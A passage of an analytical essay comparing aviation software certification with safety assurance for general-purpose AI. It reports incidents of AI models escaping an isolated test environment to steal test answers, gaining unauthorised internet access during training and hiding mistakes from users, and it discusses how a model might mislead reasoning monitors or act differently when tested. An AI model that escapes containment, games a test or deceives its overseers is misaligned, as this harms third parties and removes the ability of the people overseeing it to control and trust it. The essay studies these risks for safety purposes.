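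A learning system keeps changing in service, so nobody can approve each version beforehand. The FAA would instead have to approve the way it learns, and suggests that this might need new regulations, which could require active monitoring or repeated certification. It considers such systems a research subject and expected them to stay at an early stage for more than three years. It thought internationally agreed methods for learned systems in highly critical functions might be possible in three to five years (2027 to 2029).

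The FAA encourages companies to start where the risk is low, for example with experimental aircraft or small drones. On a small drone, Level D may be appropriate even for a system that could cause a loss of control, whereas on an airliner the same failure could require Level A.

The FAA and NASA are studying a framework, the Overarching Properties, for cases that the usual methods do not fit. A developer has to argue that a system has three properties. "Intent" means that the specified behaviour is what people want, "correctness" means that the system behaves as specified in foreseeable conditions, and "innocuity" means that anything else it does is harmless. The developer of the runway detector that also marked neighbouring runways would have to argue that this behaviour was harmless, because nobody had required it.

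The FAA considers innocuity the largest challenge for AI. It planned research to catalogue the kinds of unexpected behaviour learned systems show, so that designers could allow for them. The FAA and Boeing lacked this sort of knowledge when they assessed the 787's batteries.

Under the roadmap, the FAA also planned to draft a policy statement by the end of 2024. It would tell applicants to disclose any use of AI early and to expect FAA staff to be directly involved. Papers setting out stable policy for particular uses were due in early 2026, but the advisory circulars had no date. In July 2026, *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, still described both regulators as developing their guidance.

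### What each approach keeps and replaces

| | EASA | ARP6983 / ED-324 | FAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps | Safety assessment, assurance levels and conventional development of code and hardware | The same, with DO-178C and DO-254 unchanged | The same, along with the existing regulations for aircraft systems |
| Replaces | Tracing requirements to the design, with data requirements, training records and measured performance | The same link, with objectives that depend on the assurance level | The same link, with evidence agreed for each project and more emphasis on testing the finished model |
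| Leaves out for now | Assurance Levels A and B, and learning in service | Levels A and B, learning in service, and every kind of learning except supervised | Highly critical functions, until there is more experience, and learning in service |

All three keep the safety assessment and the methods for showing that code matches a design, but they replace the link in the old chain of evidence between the requirements and the learned model. None restores traceability to individual weights or offers a real substitute for structural coverage.

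The exclusion of Levels A and B affects small systems as well as ambitious ones such as automatic landing. Luettig and colleagues built a small learned system that recognises which light is connected to an aircraft computer by its electrical behaviour. It needs only Level D for ordinary cabin lighting but Level A for emergency lighting. If the system mistook another device for a light and switched that device on, it could start a fire, which the researchers classed as catastrophic.

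### Whether the existing rules are enough

Many engineers in industry think regulators need to change very little. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) reports a panel discussion in which Kyle Ford of the avionics maker Collins Aerospace argued that there was no need to reinvent assurance. He said engineers verify a function by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whether it uses a neural network or conventional software. The Aerospace Industries Association also wants systems that do the same job to meet the same safety requirements, with new rules only where the existing ones leave a gap.

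Section 25.1309 specifies what risks are acceptable but leaves designers to decide how to build a system. The FAA points out that such regulations also worked when software was new, and expects them to be adequate for learned AI. Dmitriev and colleagues found that even DO-178C causes few problems for machine learning at Level D.

Ford also stressed that a frozen model is deterministic. This is a weaker argument, because a deterministic model can still be unpredictable. Wes Ryan, the panel's moderator and a former FAA certification specialist, said the challenge was proving predictability rather than performance.

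The case for new rules is strongest from Level C upwards. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) assesses a network that reads airport signs against the extra objectives at that level, and reports the familiar problems with traceability and coverage. The FAA acknowledges that its existing guidance for software and complex hardware is inadequate for learned systems. It adds that engineers may be unable to complete a failure modes and effects analysis, because they may not be able to identify how a network could go wrong.

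The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to, because the FAA can keep its regulations and still need new guidance on how to comply with them. For a simple advisory function at Level D, the existing rules and guidance seem sufficient if developers add some evidence about the data and the model. At Level C, developers need an agreed replacement for the objectives they cannot meet. Leaving each project to work this out separately also has drawbacks. The FAA admits that uncertainty about acceptable methods discourages companies, and Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that developers may have to do the work twice if the two authorities ask for different evidence.

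### What regulators have approved

Collins Aerospace has come closest to approval with a function that recommends the best cruising altitude to pilots. A small neural network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computing power. The function is Level D because the pilots decide whether to follow its advice.

Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating conditions, an account of the data and training, and test results. After more than a year, the two agreed on what evidence Collins could use to show compliance, and the FAA recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper. The agreement applies to several of the FAA's minimum standards for aircraft equipment, but it does not by itself show that the FAA has approved equipment containing the network.

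The example is also easy, as Collins intended. A conventional algorithm already does the same job, so engineers can use it to calculate the right answer and compare the network's output with that. They have no such algorithm for recognising an aircraft in a camera image.

The Swiss company Daedalean is attempting that harder task at Level C. Its PilotEye system looks for other aircraft and hazards such as birds and parachutes, and alerts the pilots. Warwick reported in *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use* that the company expected certification by the end of 2024 or early 2025. In June 2025, AIN's *Situational intelligence certifiable AI empowering pilots* reported that Daedalean was still working with the FAA and EASA on PilotEye and a helicopter version. That October, the pilots' association AOPA wrote that no regulator had yet certified safety-critical AI for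 civil aviation.

EASA was also considering systems that warn pilots when they may run off the end of a runway. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois named these as the likely first approval. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of 2025, but neither regulator appears to have announced one by early December 2026.

The collision-avoidance system ACAS X could count as an earlier example under a broader definition. The FAA says ACAS X standards use risk models developed through machine learning. But the system's original tables come from an explicit model that engineers can examine, so regulators could accept them without solving the problem that PilotEye presents.

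## How far the comparison holds for general-purpose AI

The learned components that aviation regulators are considering each perform one task, such as recommending a cruising altitude. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model behind ChatGPT, answers questions, writes programs and operates computers, and nobody writes a specification for each task. Its developers train it and then test it to find out what it does.

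### The argument from airliners

Writers on AI safety often contrast general-purpose AI with aviation. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026), for example, compares aircraft software, which engineers can check against strict requirements, with neural networks, whose benchmark scores do not reliably predict how the networks will behave in use.

OpenAI reported that in July 2026, models taking a test of hacking skills escaped from an isolated environment and broke into a database containing the answers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried* (2026), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, likened the incident to a new aeroplane that crashed during a test flight and "fell on people who weren't even passengers".

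OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) also compares AI with aviation, and acknowledges that safety arguments as rigorous as aviation's are hard to make for AI "due to the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability".

The full argument goes roughly like this:

1. The acceptable rate of catastrophic failures is too low to establish by testing alone.
2. Airliner engineers make up the difference by understanding the design well enough to say how it will behave between tests.
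3. Nobody understands a general-purpose model that well.
4. A general-purpose model could cause a catastrophe.
5. Developers therefore cannot yet justify as much confidence that their models will not cause a catastrophe as engineers have in an airliner.

The third premise is about more than the size of the models. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) points out that two networks can do equally well on their training data but compute their answers in essentially different ways, and so behave differently on new inputs. The fourth premise is the most disputed and depends partly on what a model has access to. The conclusion is about the evidence for a model's safety, so it could be true even of a model that is in fact safe.

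### Making the instructions complete

Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, accepts that nobody can trace a language model's behaviour to requirements, and instead applies aviation's demands to the model's written instructions. These include system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) and AGENTS.md files (instructions for AI agents working on a software project).

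Zietsman wants each document to link its claims to ways of checking them, say what evidence would be good enough, and include an "epoch limit", a statement of when the document stops being valid. DO-330, the standard for software tools, already has a similar rule for when a qualified tool moves to a new operating environment. The applicant has to show that the new environment is equivalent to the old one. An AI agent's instructions usually have no such condition, so they stay in force by default.

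To find out how common the problem is, Zietsman had five AI models score 34 real documents on seven criteria. Thirty-two of the documents scored below 3.5 out of 7, and none had a stated expiry.

The finding about expiry is the more convincing of the two, because checking whether a document has an expiry condition takes little judgement. The overall scores depend on a method that Zietsman designed, as the paper acknowledges. Under an earlier version with five criteria, 37% of the same documents fell below the pass mark. The new version raised the pass mark by one point and added two criteria, one of which no document met, so the rise to 94% comes from the change in scoring. Nobody has yet shown that documents with low scores lead to more failures.

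A network that always gives the same output for the same input is just as hard to trace as a non-deterministic one, although Zietsman largely blames non-determinism for the breakdown of DO-178C when it is applied to AI systems. A complete requirement is valuable in aviation because engineers can check the code against it, but a model may not follow even a complete instruction. Zietsman concedes this and claims only that an expiry condition would prompt someone to review the document.

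### A certificate based on sampling

Levy and Perl try to measure how often a network fails without explaining it. They observe that no major set of AI rules gives a number for acceptable risk. In the first stage of their proposal, a public authority chooses the highest acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs it covers. In the second, the developer tests the network against that limit:

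1. Take an input that the network classifies correctly, such as a picture of a pedestrian.
2. Make many small random changes to it, and record the network's highest confidence in a wrong answer each time.
3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and transform them if they do not.
4. Use the curve to calculate the chance that a wrong answer will win.
5. Repeat this for other pictures, average the results and add a margin for sampling error.

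Separating the two stages is the best part of the proposal, because engineers cannot determine how much risk the public should accept by studying a network. The sampling also works reasonably well on small collision-avoidance networks. Its estimates were within 1% of the exact failure probabilities and took less than 16 minutes, while the exact calculation took hours.

The paper's main example is an emergency braking system with a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. Levy and Perl did not certify a real system, and their method could not realistically reach that figure. They say that developers can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the number of samples in advance, but do not give the answer. If the limit applied to each picture, keeping the sampling error within 10⁻⁹ with 99% confidence would take

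ln(100) ÷ (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸ pictures

At a million pictures a second, that is about 73,000 years.

A few thousand scores provide almost no evidence about the bell curve's shape six standard deviations from the average, where a one-in-a-billion failure would lie. The method relies on the curve to predict such failures because they are too rare to appear in the sample. It also starts with pictures the network gets right, so it leaves out pedestrians that the network misses even in clear conditions.

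The method is even harder to apply to language models. When researchers introduced random typing errors, the scores often failed the test for a bell curve, so the formal guarantee no longer applied. The estimates were still accurate to within 0.17 percentage points in one comparison. Levy and Perl leave general-purpose models as an open problem.

### What the Model Spec specifies

The Model Spec, a public document about how OpenAI wants its models to behave, is the closest thing they have to a specification. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* (2026), the October 2026 version has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

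The Model Spec leaves much more to judgement than the requirement for the spoiler program did. In one of its examples, a user asks for chicken pad thai, and an old order confirmation mentions a severe peanut allergy. The model should ask whether to add a note about the allergy, instead of ignoring it or telling the restaurant without permission. That is sensible, but a tester cannot work out the right answer for every other order from this example.

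In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz considers the Model Spec solid overall, but he objects that its values often conflict and that many of the new examples are so easy that they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec "an interface, not an implementation". The Spec usually describes behaviour that OpenAI hopes to achieve within three months. OpenAI acknowledges that training cannot cover every situation, and that a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. It has published tests based on the Spec's statements. These resemble the requirement-based tests for aircraft software, but nobody can trace a statement to the part of the model that implements it.

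### Operating conditions and failure targets

Nobody can define a useful operational design domain for a model that accepts any text, but a company can define one for a single product, such as an assistant that answers questions about train tickets, if it can keep the assistant to that subject.

OpenAI also restricts what its models can reach. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research, use by employees and public release. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and it has no live internet access during training. But someone has to show that these restrictions work. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, a model in training used a configuration fault to get limited internet access on 20 September 2026.

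General-purpose AI has no equivalent of the 10⁻⁹ limit either. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to have "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks before it releases a highly capable model, but people can disagree about what is sufficient. By August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules because they were out of date, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

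Models can also respond inconsistently to nearly identical requests. Levy and Perl cite a study in which minor changes to the format of harmful requests made leading models switch between refusing and complying 5% to 20% of the time. A model's refusal of one request is therefore weak evidence that it will refuse a very similar one. Engineers rely on this kind of inference between similar cases when they predict what a wing will do between two tested loads.

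### Who can stop a release

The *Preparedness Framework* gives the final decision to OpenAI. A group of its own leaders makes recommendations, which senior leadership can reject, and a board committee provides oversight.

In November 2026, OpenAI also agreed to let in four outside assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the terms for one of them, Apollo Research, which will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but cannot ask it to remove findings just because they are unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

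Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but says it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. The assessors' role also differs from that of the FAA, which can refuse to issue a type certificate.

California and the EU now have AI safety laws, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) responds to them. This makes out of date a complaint in *What Boeing’s Negligence Reveals About Corporate Incentives*, by the campaign group Center for AI Policy, that "unlike aviation, AI safety is not legislated". The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission can now evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their access to the market. However, Boeing needs the FAA's approval before an airliner enters service, while developers can release a model without the Commission's approval. OpenAI itself has called for mandatory national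 safety requirements in the United States.

### A design that keeps changing

A type certificate covers one design, and every aircraft built to it adds to the same service record. A developer can also freeze a model, but each retrained version needs new evidence.

The specification also changes quickly. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the October version came only 72 days after the previous one, dated 18 August. In October, OpenAI changed the principle on controlling side effects so that users can override it. Aircraft engineers who changed a safety requirement in this way would have to trace the effects through the design and tests. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the new version.

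### Reporting what goes wrong

In September 2026, OpenAI introduced a voluntary system for reporting unexpected model behaviour and published six reports. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* (2026), OpenAI plans to disclose straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. More complex cases can take longer.

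OpenAI's regular disclosures of AI misbehavior could become a useful counterpart to aviation's reporting system, but they depend on what the company notices and chooses to disclose. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026) notes that OpenAI had acknowledged some earlier incidents only after outsiders reported them. The company said in a blog post, quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* (2026), that AI developers had no shared standard for what to disclose.

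The reports also cannot show how often models misbehave. The FAA could compare two battery failures with 52,000 flight hours and see that Boeing's forecast was wrong. But OpenAI describes individual incidents and warns readers not to infer a frequency from them.

OpenAI can stop its models faster than any regulator could ground a fleet. After the September escape, it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. IT之家 reports that a central control system can now stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. But OpenAI gives the order itself, whereas the FAA can ground an airliner even if its manufacturer objects.

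### What a safety case can add

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. OpenAI has begun to use safety cases, although it calls them an "aspirational north star".

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that early proposals for AI safety cases justified the approach by its use in other safety-critical industries. Engineers in those industries do a lot of work before they can argue that a system is safe. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) describes how they check that the requirements deal with every hazard, then look for new hazards that the solutions create, such as the failure of a fire suppression system. A safety case can organise this evidence and expose gaps in it, but cannot replace what is missing.

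Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that secrecy about tests and safety measures also makes it hard for outsiders to verify a company's claims. They propose documentation and liability rules that draw partly on aviation software.

OpenAI's case depends on several layers of protection because the company cannot yet fully rely on a model's alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend). OpenAI contains models on isolated computers during training and uses monitors to watch their reasoning and actions. Aircraft engineers would ask whether these layers can fail together. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning works best if the model writes down what it is going to do. A model capable enough to escape from its isolated computer may also be able to mislead the monitor, so multiplying the two failure probabilities could badly understate the risk that both fail.

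### Medicines and what trials can show

Regulators approve medicines based on trial results, even though nobody can derive all of a medicine's effects from its chemical structure. This is a good objection to the idea that people should never rely on something they do not fully understand.

Trials are much better at measuring common effects than rare ones. If 3,000 patients take a medicine and none has a particular reaction, researchers can say with 95% confidence that it affects no more than about one patient in 1,000. If the true rate is one in 10,000, a trial of that size has a 74% chance of missing the reaction, which will affect about 100 people in every million who take the medicine. Regulators can accept this risk because patients benefit from the medicine, the harm usually affects one patient at a time, and doctors can report it.

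A medicine also has a stated use. Zietsman notes that international guidance on clinical trials requires sponsors to define the effect they are measuring before the trial begins. A general-purpose model has too many uses for developers to define every relevant effect in advance. It might also behave differently during a test than in ordinary use. The Model Spec tells models to treat the side effects of their actions as real even when a task appears to be an evaluation, which suggests that OpenAI takes this possibility seriously.

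AI services collect data much faster than medical trials or airlines. If a service handles a billion requests a day, three days without a particular failure would show with 95% confidence that it happens less than once in a billion requests. But at that rate, it could still happen almost every day. To show with the same confidence that a catastrophe would happen less than once a century, the service would have to run for about 300 years without one. Heavier use would not shorten the wait, because more requests provide more evidence but also more chances of failure.

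These calculations assume that someone notices every failure. This is doubtful, because OpenAI's own reports describe models that hid their mistakes from users.

### Most uses are not dangerous

A model that suggests recipes does not need to meet a 10⁻⁹ requirement. Aviation standards do not require this of all software either, and they set no objectives for Level E software, whose failure has no effect on safety. When a task has limited consequences, ordinary testing and a good service record can be enough.

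Aviation assigns these levels to functions, though, and the 787's partitioning stops a Level E program from interfering with a Level A one. The same general-purpose model might suggest recipes for one person and run programs on a company's servers for another. The models that broke into Hugging Face were supposed to be taking a test in which a wrong answer would have harmed nobody, but the way they looked for the right answer harmed another company. A developer can justify less assurance for a low-risk use if it can show that the model cannot do anything more dangerous.

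### Learning from accidents

Aviation's present rules developed over time, and much of what engineers know came from crashes. *AI as a science and three obstacles to alignment strategies* objects to the idea that AI developers should learn to steer their models before making them more capable. It points out that the Wright brothers made progress by testing gliders, and built a wind tunnel when they found that the accepted data were wrong.

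The history supports experimenting, but the Wright brothers also used their measurements to design the next aircraft, so they were learning to predict as well. The National Academies note that the brothers accepted more risk than people accept from flying today. By 2022, a person could expect to take one commercial jet flight a day for about 25,000 years before being in a fatal accident.

Learning from failures works only if people survive them and the lessons apply to the next design. Engineers may learn little about a new ability in an AI model from service data on its predecessor. OpenAI attributed its recent incidents partly to models advancing faster than it had expected, so its experience with earlier models had not prepared it for the newer ones. As Adler's comparison suggests, the failures can also harm people who never agreed to take part in the experiment.

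### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research, which tries to work out how a network reaches its answers, could give developers some of the understanding they lack. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues want researchers to learn how patterns in the training data shape a model's internal structure and its behaviour on new inputs. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four outside assessors, is analysing models' internal workings to monitor and debug training.

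Even an incomplete explanation could help testers choose better tests. But to rule out a dangerous behaviour, researchers would need to show that nothing in the model can produce it, which is much harder than finding one mechanism that does. Reviewers could rule out dangerous behaviour in the flap program because they could read its code.

Tests can also show whether an explanation is any good. Researchers could use it to predict what a model will do in unusual situations, then compare the predictions with the results, as Boeing's engineers did with the strain in the 787's wing. If the predictions held, developers would have better grounds for trusting the model between tests. After retraining the model, they would have to check that the explanation still applied.
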